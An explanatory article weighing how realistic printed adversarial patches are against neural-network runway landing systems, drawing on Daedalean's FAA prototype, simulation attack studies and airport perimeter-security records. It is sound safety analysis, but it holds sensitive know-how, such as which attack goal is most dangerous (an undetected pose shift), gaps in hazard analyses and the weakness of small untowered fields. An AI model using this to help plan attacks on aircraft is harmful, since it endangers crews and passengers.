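# How realistic physical attacks on aircraft vision systems are

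## How a camera-based landing system finds the runway

A visual landing system uses a camera and a computer to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway. Airliners that land automatically today mostly follow radio beams from the Instrument Landing System (ILS), which needs expensive equipment beside the runway that many small airfields don't have. A visual system needs only the runway, and it keeps working when somebody jams or fakes satellite navigation signals. The software that reads the camera image is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on many example images rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

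Security researchers have shown, first on image files and then with printed sheets, that a computed pattern can make a neural network report an object that is not there or miss one that is. Some of them conclude that a pattern on or near a runway could mislead an aircraft during its descent. Aviation engineers reply that the attacker would need access to guarded ground, a very large pattern, and a false reading that persists as the aircraft approaches, despite monitoring by the crew and other instruments. The two sides are often discussing different cases, such as an image file, a light aircraft two kilometres out or a drone above a landing pad, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

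### The last few kilometres of a flight

On final approach, an aircraft flies straight towards the runway and descends along the glide slope, a line usually angled about 3 degrees to the ground. It loses roughly 52 metres of height for each kilometre it travels, or about 320 feet per nautical mile. The near end of the runway is called the threshold. The aircraft touches down a little past it, after the flare, in which the pilot or autopilot raises the nose to soften the landing. If the crew sees a problem, it can go around, which means adding power and climbing away to try again.

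Any landing aid must at least measure how far the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline and how far above or below the glide slope. Both distances can be calculated from the aircraft's pose, which consists of three coordinates for its position and three angles for its orientation, all relative to the runway.

### Patches, and the gap between a file and a field

An adversarial patch is a visible printed or painted pattern computed to mislead a neural network. It need not resemble anything. A network uses arithmetic to turn pixels into an answer, so software can calculate how a small change in any pixel would change that answer and search for the colours that mislead the network most. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target network and can run the search on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs the search on another network and hopes that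 the target makes the same mistakes.

A digital attack writes the pattern directly into an image's pixels, so the network receives the exact numbers that the attacker computed. A physical attack changes the real scene, so printer inks, sunlight, haze, viewing angle, the lens and distance alter the pattern before it becomes pixels. Of these, the attacker controls only the ink. Woo (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, studied these changes for networks that detect vehicles in aerial images, and found that adding simulated weather to the images used to compute the pattern does not necessarily produce a better one.

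A digital success rate is therefore best read as the rate an attacker would achieve if nothing interfered between the attack and the vision system. To carry out a digital attack on a real aircraft, someone would already need access to its computer, and a person with that access has simpler ways to cause trouble.

### One documented design

Daedalean, a Swiss company, spent a year from September 2020 studying its prototype landing system with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One aim of the project was to find out whether a camera could back up other navigation when GPS fails or someone fakes its signal. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in unusual detail. The FAA put the 140-page document on its website in May 2022, according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean Concluded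 a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. Outsiders can therefore read how the networks fit together, but a white-box attack also requires the networks' weights, the millions of numbers set during training.

What follows describes a prototype of 2021, and its developers expected a production version to differ.

The camera was mounted under the right wing of a Cessna 182, a four-seat propeller aircraft, and faced forward. It took six images a second, each 3,000 by 4,096 pixels. Its global shutter exposed the whole frame at once, which avoids the skewed shapes that a phone camera produces when it moves quickly.

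A neural network, the runway detector, searches the full image for runways, and conventional tracking software follows each one from frame to frame. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) analysed Daedalean's system for spotting other aircraft, which uses the same combination. The pilot or the flight plan then determines the target runway. The detector puts a tight box around it, and the software enlarges that box to three times its size, cuts out the contents and resizes them to 128 by 128 pixels for a second neural network. The enlarged box includes the ground around the runway, which matters for security. If the factor of three applies to each side, the runway's original box fills only a ninth of the image the second network receives.

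That second network, the runway extractor, reduces the small image to six numbers. Two are the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's sides would meet if extended to the horizon. Three are angles that define how the runway lies in the image, and the last is the distance to the threshold in pixels. The designers considered using the runway's four corners instead, but saw that trees or weather can hide a corner and that a small error in locating one can cause a large error in the computed position.

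Such errors do the most harm to the height estimate. In the image from a camera at height *h* above the centreline of a runway of width *W*, looking along it, the two sides converge at an angle of 2·arctan(*W*/2*h*). For a runway 30 metres wide, this angle grows from about 17 degrees at a height of 100 metres to 33 degrees at 50 metres. At 100 metres, an error of one degree in the angle changes the computed height by about 6 metres.

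Conventional software called the pose converter turns the six numbers into a pose, using the runway's real width from an onboard database. It needs the width because a single camera cannot distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one far away. For example, a runway 30 metres wide at 1,500 metres looks the same as one twice as wide and twice as long at 3,000 metres. If the stored width is 5 per cent too small, the computed distance and height are also 5 per cent too small, but the glide slope angle is still correct because it depends on their ratio.

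Finally, a Kalman filter smooths the position estimate over time. It predicts the aircraft's position from earlier readings, then combines that prediction with the new reading, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. This limits the effect of a single frame with a large error.

The extractor also outputs an uncertainty estimate. It consists of four networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights, and the software averages their answers. When their answers differ, the uncertainty estimate goes up. Balduzzi and colleagues also designed monitors to detect images unlike anything the networks were trained to handle. One monitor uses a rough position from satellite navigation and motion sensors to check that the aircraft is where the system is supposed to work. The monitors were unfinished at the time of the flight tests, and the team switched them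 off.

### Where the system is meant to work, and for whom

A system's operational volume is the range of distances and angles in which it should function. The main limits for this prototype are listed below, along with the light and ground conditions.

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles (about 560 m to 3.7 km) |
| Glide slope angle | 2.5 to 8 degrees |
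| Sideways deviation from the centreline | less than 5 degrees |
| Camera direction relative to the runway | less than 30 degrees |
| Light | daytime, sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon |
| Visibility | more than 4 km |
| Runway | hard surface, visible markings, listed in the database |

On a 3-degree slope, the aircraft enters this volume at a height of nearly 200 metres and leaves it at about 30 metres. A light aircraft at 70 knots takes about a minute and a half to cross it. The volume excludes the last 560 metres before the threshold, the flare and the touchdown. The prototype kept giving guidance down to the ground during the tests, but Balduzzi and colleagues did not evaluate that part, so a claim about misleading the system just above the runway concerns a capability its designers had not yet offered.

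In the first of the two uses Balduzzi and colleagues had in mind, the system advises a pilot. A cockpit display shows the camera picture with the runway's outline drawn over it, next to indicators of how far the aircraft has strayed from the glide slope. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the outline fits the runway in the picture, the computed pose must be right, provided the database is correct. A pilot can therefore catch a false reading by looking at the screen.

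The second use is full autonomy. The same numbers go to an autopilot, and an extension of the system or a separate system handles the final stretch. No human is there to compare the outline with the runway, so a network error that might only be an annoyance in the first use could cause an accident in the second. A claim about an attack therefore means little unless it specifies the use.

### What went wrong without an attacker

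The team flew the prototype on eighteen approaches over two flights in Florida on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board. On the first approach, the system locked on at about 1.9 nautical miles and for most of the way stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path that GPS recorded. The prototype measures vertical deviation from a point one kilometre beyond the threshold, so 0.3 degrees equals about 25 metres of height at the outer edge of the operational volume and 8 metres at the inner edge. GPS itself had an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres.

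The system's failures are more useful for judging attacks because they show how it behaves in difficult scenes. At Vero Beach, an airport that was not in the networks' training data, the system gave no guidance on two of four approaches to one runway. A parallel runway had come into view first, and the system never established a track on the correct one. Its reported uncertainty rose sharply, and it withheld its output. During hard turns on other approaches, it lost the runway for a few seconds because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. On one approach, a slightly wrong runway width in the database made it underestimate distance and height, but the glide slope angle stayed accurate, as the geometry predicts.

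As the light faded on the second flight, the system locked on later and later. It did not engage on the final landing, which was well after the hours it was designed for. The FAA pilots noted that they could still see a runway in the evening when the system could not detect it.

The strangest error came in cruise between airports, when the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with its two ends. This suggests that a large enough shape of the right kind can fool the detector by accident, and a pattern designed by an attacker ought to do at least as well for its size. But the river feature was hundreds of metres long, and the error was brief and happened nowhere near a landing. In most of the other failures, the system gave no guidance instead of false guidance, which is the milder outcome for a pilot in daylight.

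### What is flying in late 2026

Very few aircraft seem to be exposed to this kind of attack today. No passenger aircraft appears to be certified to land using a neural network that processes camera images.

Garmin's Autoland, the automatic landing system that has spread fastest among light aircraft, might seem to be a counterexample. It is for emergencies such as a pilot losing consciousness. A passenger presses a button, or the system starts by itself when the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, flies there and lands. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reported in October that it is now in more than 2,500 aircraft of more than 15 models. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which ended in a safe landing.

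Autoland flies a precision GPS approach, according to AVweb's *Garmin Announces Emergency Autoland*, and does not use a camera to find the runway. Garmin's engineers first tried GPS alone for the last part of the landing, but the results were mixed and varied with the day's signal, Twin & Turbine reported, so they added a radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Garmin said in Avionics News (2021) that GPS altitude is too inaccurate for the flare and that runways are not all flat. Plane & Pilot's *Garmin Autoland* lists the special hardware as an autopilot, an automatic throttle, the radar altimeter and electronically controlled brakes. A printed pattern beside the runway would not affect any of these systems, so the 2,500 aircraft should not be cited as targets for patches. Autoland is exposed to false GPS signals, but that is a different attack.

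Test aircraft have been making vision-based landings for years. Air & Space's *Automated Landings—Even at Small Airports—Are About to Get Easier* describes how researchers at the Technical University of Munich landed a four-seat Diamond DA42 in Austria without the pilot's help, using a computer that compared visible and infrared camera images with the GPS position. Airbus tested an airliner in its ATTOL project, which ended in 2020 after more than 500 flights. About 450 of those flights were for collecting video, according to ASDNews' *Airbus Concludes ATTOL With Fully Autonomous Flight Tests* (2020), and six, each with five take-offs and landings, tested the automation. The project also worked with a neural network that learned to pick out the runway, which its developers describe in Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*. Daedalean's system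 is therefore not the only one that relies on learned features.

ATTOL used cameras to automate taxiing as well as take-off and landing, and later Airbus projects continued the work on taxiing. One of them, DragonFly, tested audio warnings of obstacles, help with speed control and guidance to the runway at Toulouse (Airbus, 2023). Its successor, Optimate, began on an electric truck fitted out as a test bench, and Airbus (2024) planned to demonstrate automated taxiing on an A350 at the end of 2024. None of this is a product yet, and in June 2026 Airbus (2026) described its camera-based landing application as still in the research phase and "far from commercial certification". The camera is intended as an additional, independent source of position, so the aircraft would still have other instruments whose readings could differ from the camera's.

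Daedalean's first product was to be PilotEye, which detects other aircraft, not runways. Around 2023 the company announced that it had applied for FAA approval, but no approval appears to have been announced since. The drone maker Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025, and AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that the buyer would now prioritise uncrewed aircraft. When it completed the purchase in January, Destinus (2026) said that the civil work would continue alongside defence. If camera-based landing matures on uncrewed aircraft first, there will be no pilot on board to look out of the window.

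The rules are unfinished too. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet answered the public comments by September 2026. That proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. Europe is therefore closer to having rules for systems that advise pilots than for fully autonomous ones. How exposed aircraft are to attacks over the next few years will depend a good deal on which of these two kinds of system regulators approve, and for which aircraft.

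### The tests a claimed attack must pass

1. The attack must produce a specific wrong output that would endanger a specific aircraft, and not merely lower a network's score.
2. Somebody must be able to put the pattern in place, on the airfield or on the land under the approach, and have it stay there until the aircraft comes.
3. From the approaching aircraft, the pattern must look large enough for the camera to resolve it.
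4. It must go on working as the viewpoint and light change and motion blurs the image.
5. Trials with printed patterns and airborne cameras must support the claim, since results on image files leave out most of the difficulty.
6. The false reading must last long enough to get through the filter and move the aircraft off its path.
7. A claim about taxiing or vertical landing needs its own figures for size and time, because there the camera is close to the ground.
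8. The crew, where there is one, and the other instruments must fail to catch the error in time.

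## Stating what an attack must achieve

The claim that a pattern "fools" a landing system can't be tested until its author states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, and what the attacker can change. Security researchers call this a threat model. *AdvScene* (2026), a method for judging patches in realistic scenes, uses one that suits a runway well. The attacker computes a pattern once and fixes it to an object, and the pattern stays the same while the camera's distance and angle change. A digital attack gives the attacker far more control, because a program can recompute the change for every frame and alter every pixel.

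Goals also differ in how much control they require. An untargeted attack pushes the network's output as far from the truth as possible, in any direction. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a study of attacks on small drones, points out that this gives the attacker no control over the outcome and might even improve the network's performance. A targeted attack pushes the output towards a value the attacker has chosen. This control matters when an aircraft is landing, because the Kalman filter will smooth out much of the error if the computed position jumps left in one frame and right in the next. To bring the aircraft down in the wrong place, the attacker needs errors that point the same way in frame after frame.

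### Hiding the runway, inventing one, or shifting the pose

An attacker could want the system to miss the real runway, to detect a runway where there is none, or to compute a wrong pose while reporting normal operation. The hazard analysis in the FAA report on Daedalean's prototype covers the same outcomes, but as results of faults rather than attacks. Balduzzi and colleagues rated each outcome on aviation's usual severity scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic.

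| Failure | System advises a pilot | No pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Runway not detected, with or without an alert | Minor | Minor |
| False runway detected | Minor | Not rated |
| Guidance lost, with an alert | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, no alert | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, with an alert | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, no alert | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |

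The ratings for flights with a pilot assume daylight and good visibility, so the pilot can always land by eye. The ratings for flights without a pilot are only an example, because full autonomy was outside the project's scope. Most of them assume the aircraft has another way to land.

An attack that hides the runway does the least harm. A pilot who gets no guidance looks out of the window and carries on. Without a pilot, the attack is more serious if guidance stops with no alert. The autopilot then holds its attitude and altitude, and a higher-level system has to detect from this that the landing has failed and start again.

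A false runway must get past more checks. The pilot sees a small picture of whatever the system has found and can tell that it is not the runway. The software also matches detections against its runway database, so it should accept a false runway only near a real one, although the prototype did track a river in cruise, which suggests that the match was not very strict. Balduzzi and colleagues gave no rating for a false runway without a pilot, but they list locking on to one among the causes of wrong guidance. If the aircraft followed that guidance without an alert, the catastrophic rating would presumably apply.

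Shifting the pose is the most dangerous goal, but mainly if the system gives no alert. Wrong guidance with an alert is minor even on an aircraft with no pilot, so an attack has to defeat the monitoring as well as the network. The hazard analysis may underestimate this risk. Engineers normally hope that a wrong reading and a missing alert will be separate faults that rarely coincide, but an attacker who computes a pattern against both makes them coincide on purpose. The report's diagram of what could cause wrong guidance without an alert includes a wrong runway, a false runway and a bad database entry, but not the extractor network misreading the correct runway, which is what this attacker would want. The team drew the diagram to explain an error from the test flights, so readers shouldn't assume it covers attacks.

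The same analysis assigns each function a level that sets how rigorously engineers must develop it, with A the strictest. Guidance gets level C with a pilot and A without one. Runway detection gets only D with or without a pilot, although the detector would be the first network to process a pattern on the ground, and most published patches target detectors.

All these ratings apply to a system whose output somebody uses to land. Airliners already carry cameras that help pilots see during approach and taxiing, but Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* notes that these rarely receive operational credit, so crews can seldom rely on them to fly an approach they could not otherwise fly. An attack on one of these cameras would, at worst, produce a misleading display.

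### How large the shift must be, and how well hidden

In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023), Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues estimated how large a pose error must be to destabilise a landing approach. They tested a Beechcraft Baron, a light twin-engined aircraft, in a flight simulator. They gave the autopilot the true position, added errors to one quantity at a time, and raised the limit on those errors until the approach broke one of their rules for a stable descent. Over the last 800 metres, without wind, the aircraft tolerated errors of up to 6.5 metres sideways, 2.5 degrees in heading, 15 per cent in distance and 16 per cent in height. At the start of that stretch the aircraft is about 48 metres up, so the height limit there is nearly 8 metres.

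Shoouri and colleagues' camera system normally had average errors of 0.28 metres sideways and 0.69 metres in height. An attacker would have to produce a sideways error more than twenty times that average. Even then, the error would break only a limit on sideways speed of about 1.5 metres per second, and a pilot or a later correction could still save the landing. However, Shoouri and colleagues tried only five samples of varying error for each limit. A smaller error might do damage if it were steady and in one direction, chosen by an attacker to do the most harm.

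The error must also get past any consistency check. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a check designed for unfamiliar images, where a network's own uncertainty estimate is least reliable and the network can report low uncertainty and still be badly wrong. The network locates known points such as the runway's corners, and conventional software computes a pose from them. The software then calculates where those points should appear from that pose, and rejects the reading if they are too far from where the network placed them, given its stated uncertainty. GPS receivers use a similar method to reject a faulty satellite signal.

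The four runway corners give eight image coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, so the check has two surplus numbers to work with. A pattern that drags one corner out of place produces a runway of impossible shape, which the check has a good chance of detecting. But if a pattern moved all four corners to where they would appear from some other position, the check would find no mismatch, however large the error. That attack is much harder to build. Daedalean's extractor outputs six numbers for six unknowns, which leaves no surplus for this kind of check, so the system must rely on its other monitors.

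### What an outsider could learn about the network

A white-box attack needs the model's weights, which a published design like Daedalean's does not include. The training images are usually unavailable too. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a public collection of runway images, notes that studies of camera-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe their datasets in detail.

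Someone can know more about a vision system than an outsider but less than its maker. When Boeing asked researchers at Berkeley to test TaxiNet, its experimental network for steering an aircraft along a runway on the ground, it gave them the network without describing the images used to train it, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They could still test in 30-second simulator runs whether it kept the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, as Boeing required. Someone with access to an installed landing system might similarly be able to test it by showing it images and recording its outputs. That would still be far harder than downloading the public networks that most attack papers use, because a maker would sell the network as part of an approved aircraft installation, not as a file.

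The maker would also freeze the network's weights before approval, so the network couldn't learn from an attack. A pattern that works on one aircraft should then work on all others with the same software until the maker gets a new version approved. Secrecy therefore protects the fleet well only until somebody breaks it.

The remaining option is a transfer attack, for which the attacker trains a substitute model. Training one has become easier. *LARD* (2023), the first version of the runway collection, reported that, as far as its authors knew, only private aviation companies were then applying deep learning to runway detection from forward-facing cameras. The collection made more than 14,000 training images of 32 runways available to everyone else.

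Published figures vary so widely that it is unclear how well a pattern would carry over from such a substitute. *针对低空安防智能目标检测技术的对抗攻击方法研究*, a Chinese study of attacks on detection software for low-altitude security, reports an average success rate of about 79 per cent against YOLOv8, a popular family of detectors, and more than 65 per cent when a patch made for one version was used on another, closely related one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed an altered stop sign that other researchers had designed against a detector called Faster R-CNN, and it succeeded only 5 per cent of the time against their own copy of that detector. They suspect that their copy, though the same in design, had different weights.

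An avionics network would have a different design and different training images from the substitute used to develop the attack, and it would crop and shrink the picture differently. No published study appears to have measured how well attacks transfer to an avionics network, so the success rate from a white-box test can't be assumed to hold for an attack that depends on transfer.

### Attacks on runway and guidance networks so far

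There are few published attacks on networks of this kind, and all are digital. The size of the change, called the budget, matters most in reading them. It is usually the most the attack may change any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, come closest to the landing problem. They aimed to build a defence in which several parties train a shared network without exchanging their images. They attacked the network with seven standard algorithms on 2,221 synthetic LARD images and 103 frames from real landings. Under attack, the undefended network's error was 52.5 per cent on the synthetic images and 59.1 per cent on the real ones. The defence cut these to 21.4 and 29.0 per cent, close to the defended network's 19.5 and 26.3 per cent without an attack.

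It is hard to judge from these numbers how dangerous the attack would be. Li and colleagues do not state how much the attack was allowed to change each image, so a reader can't tell whether the altered images looked normal or ruined. Their 59 per cent error is an average over six quantities (distance along the approach, two path angles and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll), so the height error could be almost any size. The baseline is also poor, since the other networks they tested had errors of 23 to 30 per cent on clean synthetic images. They trained the defence on the same attack algorithms they tested it against, which gave it an advantage. They did not print the attacks or fly an aircraft, and they tested each image separately, so no wrong estimate affected an aircraft's path.

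In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) used an attacked network's wrong estimates to steer a simulated aircraft. The network was a version of TaxiNet that estimates a taxiing aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, and they had full access to it. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.021, about 2 per cent of the brightness scale. The aircraft, taxiing at 5 metres per second, left the runway, whose edge was 10 metres from the centreline. They then added a safety filter that calculates every position the aircraft could be in, given an attack of that size, and overrides the steering if any of them is too risky. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting point.

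This is good evidence that small errors can add up when the network is in control, but weak evidence about a physical attack, because the images were only 8 by 16 pixels and the attack set all 128 values directly. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a taxiing network with the same input size, in which each value is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in a 256-pixel box of a larger image. A dark mark on the ground would have to cover about 94 per cent of a box before it affected the average much, while a bright one would need to cover only about 6 per cent. An attacker with paint can't adjust 128 such averages separately ten times a second.

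The defence has the opposite limitation because its guarantee covers only small changes to each pixel, however many pixels change, while a patch makes large changes to a few. A bright sheet on the tarmac could change some pixels by more than the 0.021 limit, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues studied another network that Boeing has opened to outside analysis, a classifier that sorts obstacles ahead of an aircraft into vehicles, people and anything unfamiliar. They took 20 images that it had classified correctly and searched mathematically for alterations that changed the answer. When they limited the size of the alterations to 0.0001, they proved that none existed for any image. At a limit of 0.01 they found one for 10 of the 20, and the search ran out of time on the rest. One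 alteration made the network classify a vehicle as an unfamiliar object, which is arguably a harmless mistake because an unfamiliar object is still an obstacle. Without any attack, the classifier was wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The second network they studied helps an aircraft avoid collisions when landing at airports without a control tower, but its inputs are positions, headings and speeds, so a printed pattern would not affect it directly.

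In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied similar mathematics to a network under development at Airbus. They checked it against noise and changes in brightness and contrast, which resemble the effects of bad weather or a poor camera more than those of a patch.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have designed a patch, digital or printed, against a network that finds runways, and nobody appears to have tested a physical attack on a landing aircraft. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial patches among the threats to air taxis' cameras, but the danger in its summary is a patch that hides another aircraft. Researchers have printed patches and filmed them from drones, but those patches had other targets.

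### From a detection score to an accident

The most common mistake in this field is to report a lower detection score as if it were a crash. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), for example, reports that its patches cut average precision by up to 87.86 per cent. Average precision reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct, across a whole set of images. If a patch did the same to a runway detector, the direct result would be missing guidance, which Balduzzi and colleagues rate as minor with a pilot on board. To show that an attack would cause an accident, a study also needs evidence that the guidance would be lost at a dangerous moment, that no alert would follow, and that neither a pilot nor another instrument would compensate for the loss.

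Wang and colleagues measured this gap for cars. They printed stop signs with five published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software. The attacks succeeded against the detector alone between 5 and 71 per cent of the time. In the full system, none made the car run the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, because the car always detected and tracked the sign before it needed to brake. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and one detector still recognised the altered sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

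The 71 per cent is an average over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres that detector could not detect an ordinary stop sign either. Averaged in the same way, it missed the unaltered sign about 66 per cent of the time, so the attack added about 5 percentage points. A success rate for a runway patch should therefore be compared with how often the system misses the same runway, at the same distances, without the patch.

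None of this proves that the full system is safe. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the sizes at which a sign appears to an approaching car and the distance the car needs to stop, the rate of violations rose by around 70 per cent. The earlier attacks had failed partly because their designers had targeted the detector rather than the whole car. An attack designed around an aircraft's approach path could likewise do better than any published detection score suggests.

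## Who can reach the runway and the land under the approach

People get into American airports dozens of times a year despite the fences and guards. That record does not support the argument, which engineers who doubt these attacks tend to make, that an attacker could not get in to lay a pattern. But laying a pattern on a runway would require working there unseen and leaving something large behind, and the record contains hardly any case of someone doing both.

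Access differs between four kinds of ground: the runway, the taxiways and aprons (where aircraft park and load), the grass between the pavement and the fence, and the land outside the fence under the approach.

### Behind the fence at an airline airport

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets minimum security standards for about 440 commercial airports, and each airport's operator applies them day to day. *Aviation Security* (2016), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes the air operations area as the part of an airport that includes runways, taxiways and aprons. In some or all of that area, everyone must display an airport badge.

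Many people hold airport badges. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general uses "aviation worker" for anyone who works at an airport, including airport and airline employees, contractors, and the staff of vendors, tenants and government agencies (DHS OIG, 2016). Among the 11 airports that GAO contacted, the smallest had 30 badged workers and a perimeter of five or six miles, and the largest had about 60,000 badged workers and a 37-mile perimeter.

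At an airport with a control tower, even someone with a badge needs the controller's permission to walk or drive onto a runway or taxiway. A stranger with a badge attracts less attention on the apron, but dozens of people may be close enough to see what he is doing. A pattern on the apron would affect only a camera that guides taxiing.

Federal rules require certified airports to have safeguards against people and vehicles straying into the areas where aircraft move. Sottile reports in *A death on Denver airport's runway highlights the challenge* that the minimum fence height is 6 to 8 feet, depending on the TSA-approved plan, and that TSA does not require electronic intruder detection. Many airports have cameras or sensors anyway, and four of the 11 that GAO contacted had staff patrolling the perimeter continuously.

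How well perimeter security works must depend partly on the airport's size. LaGuardia in New York covers 663 acres, about one square mile, while Denver's airport covers nearly 53 square miles (Jacobson 2026, *Are airport perimeter security breaches a problem?*). According to GAO, TSA and the FBI jointly assessed the vulnerability of only 81 of the 437 commercial airports, or 19 per cent, between 2009 and 2015.

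### How soon somebody would notice a new marking

Part 139 of the US aviation regulations requires airports certified for airline service to conduct an inspection every day. *Self-inspection program* (eCFR, rule text as of August 2026) also requires one when construction, weather or another unusual condition may affect safety, and immediately after an accident or incident. Inspectors must have yearly training that covers the airport's signs, markings and lighting. The airport must correct unsafe conditions promptly and keep a record of each inspection for at least 12 months.

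ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets the international standard in Annex 14 to the Chicago Convention. The standard calls for at least one inspection a day of the areas where aircraft move, and at least two at aerodromes built for aircraft that need 1,200 metres or more to take off. An unauthorised marking could therefore be in place for up to about a day before a formal inspection, or about half a day where two inspections are evenly spaced.

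At a busy airport, a pilot would probably soon see a pattern laid on the runway. If the runway handles 20 landings an hour, 20 crews look straight at it in the first hour. They might not know what the pattern was for, but crews report unfamiliar shapes on a runway.

A sheet or panel would also count as debris. Airports search for loose objects, which can burst a tyre or damage an engine, and some large airports have added radar or cameras that scan the runway automatically. Under a 2009 FAA specification, such equipment should detect a metal cylinder about 3 centimetres high and 4 centimetres across. A thin film of paint would probably reflect little radar, although a camera system that compares the surface with earlier images might detect it.

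Daedalean's prototype needs daylight and good visibility, which also help inspectors and pilots spot a planted pattern. An attacker could lay the pattern at night, but it would have to survive the morning's first inspection and the first few landings before it could mislead such a system.

Detecting the intruder may also be enough to end the attack, even if he escapes. After somebody damaged the fence at Leipzig/Halle in October 2026, the north runway stayed closed for about 15 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Leipzig/Halle Airport Reopens North Runway After Fence Breach* (2026). Searches found no unauthorised people or suspicious objects. Ros (2026), in *Germany investigates new security breach at Leipzig airport*, called it a "new" breach, so staff may have been more alert than usual. Still, an airport that searches like this would find a pattern many metres across, so the attacker has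 to stay undetected from the time he starts laying the pattern until the target aircraft arrives.

### Fields with no tower and little fencing

Most airfields have fewer of these safeguards. GAO notes that general aviation airports, which serve private and business flying, generally fall outside TSA's mandatory security programmes. TSA offers them voluntary guidelines instead. The Part 139 inspection rule also does not apply to airfields without a certificate, although many managers inspect their runways anyway. At airfields without a tower, no controller watches the runway or decides who may cross it.

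The table compares who is allowed on each kind of ground and who would probably notice a new marking. Airfields differ a good deal.

| Ground | Airline airport | Small field without a tower |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | Badge holders with the controller's permission; crews see it every few minutes | Pilots and airfield staff, on their own judgement; the next pilot may be hours away |
| Taxiways and aprons | Up to thousands of badge holders; many witnesses | Aircraft owners, mechanics and visitors; few witnesses |
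| Grass inside the fence | Mowing crews, electricians and wildlife staff; regular inspections | Sometimes no complete fence; whoever mows the grass |
| Land under the approach | Owners, tenants and sometimes the public; no routine airport inspection | The same people, but often closer to the runway |

Teenagers on electric bikes rode onto the runway at Oakland Southwest Airport, a small field in Michigan, in August 2026 and forced a pilot to abandon a landing. King (2026) reports in *E-Bike-Riding Teenagers Invade Airport Runway, Forcing Pilot To Abort Landing* that the airport is now planning more security. The pilot was the last check on whether the runway was clear. If an aircraft has no pilot, there may be nobody to look at the runway before it lands.

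The argument that attackers would struggle to reach the runway is therefore weakest at small airfields without ILS, where a visual landing system would be most useful. An attacker who started at dusk on a quiet field might have until the first flight the next morning to work, and that flight might be the target. Operators flying uncrewed aircraft to such a field could reduce the risk cheaply by having someone check the runway before each arrival, in person or by camera. It is unclear whether regulators will require this.

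### What the breach counts measure

The best public count of intrusions is ten years old. Pritchard and Mendoza (2016), in *Intruders breach US airport fences about every 10 days*, found 345 perimeter breaches between January 2004 and mid-February 2016 at 31 large airports that handled three-quarters of US passenger travel. Breaches averaged one every 13 days over the whole period and one every 9.5 days from 2012. In 2015 there were at least 39, or about 1.3 per airport. Several airports withheld information, so the true number was higher.

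Far fewer of these people reached aircraft or runways. An earlier version of the count, which ended in January 2015, included 268 breaches. In at least 44 of them the intruder reached a runway, taxiway or gate area, according to Security Magazine, and in five the intruder boarded a jet. Those 44 are about one breach in six, or four a year across all the airports counted. Some of the 44 may have reached only a taxiway or gate area, so the number who reached a runway could be lower.

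Official figures are much higher because they count more kinds of breach. CNN (2016) reported an average of 2,500 breaches a year in TSA data for 2009 to 2015, more than 60 times the press count for 2015. That figure covers access points inside airports as well as the perimeter, and can include a secure door left open. GAO, which analysed data from the same system, warned that its totals might overstate or understate the problem.

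People also disagree about what counts as a perimeter breach. In 2015 a woman walked onto the tarmac at San Francisco and tried to flag down a jet, but both the airport and TSA told Pritchard and Mendoza that this did not count as one.

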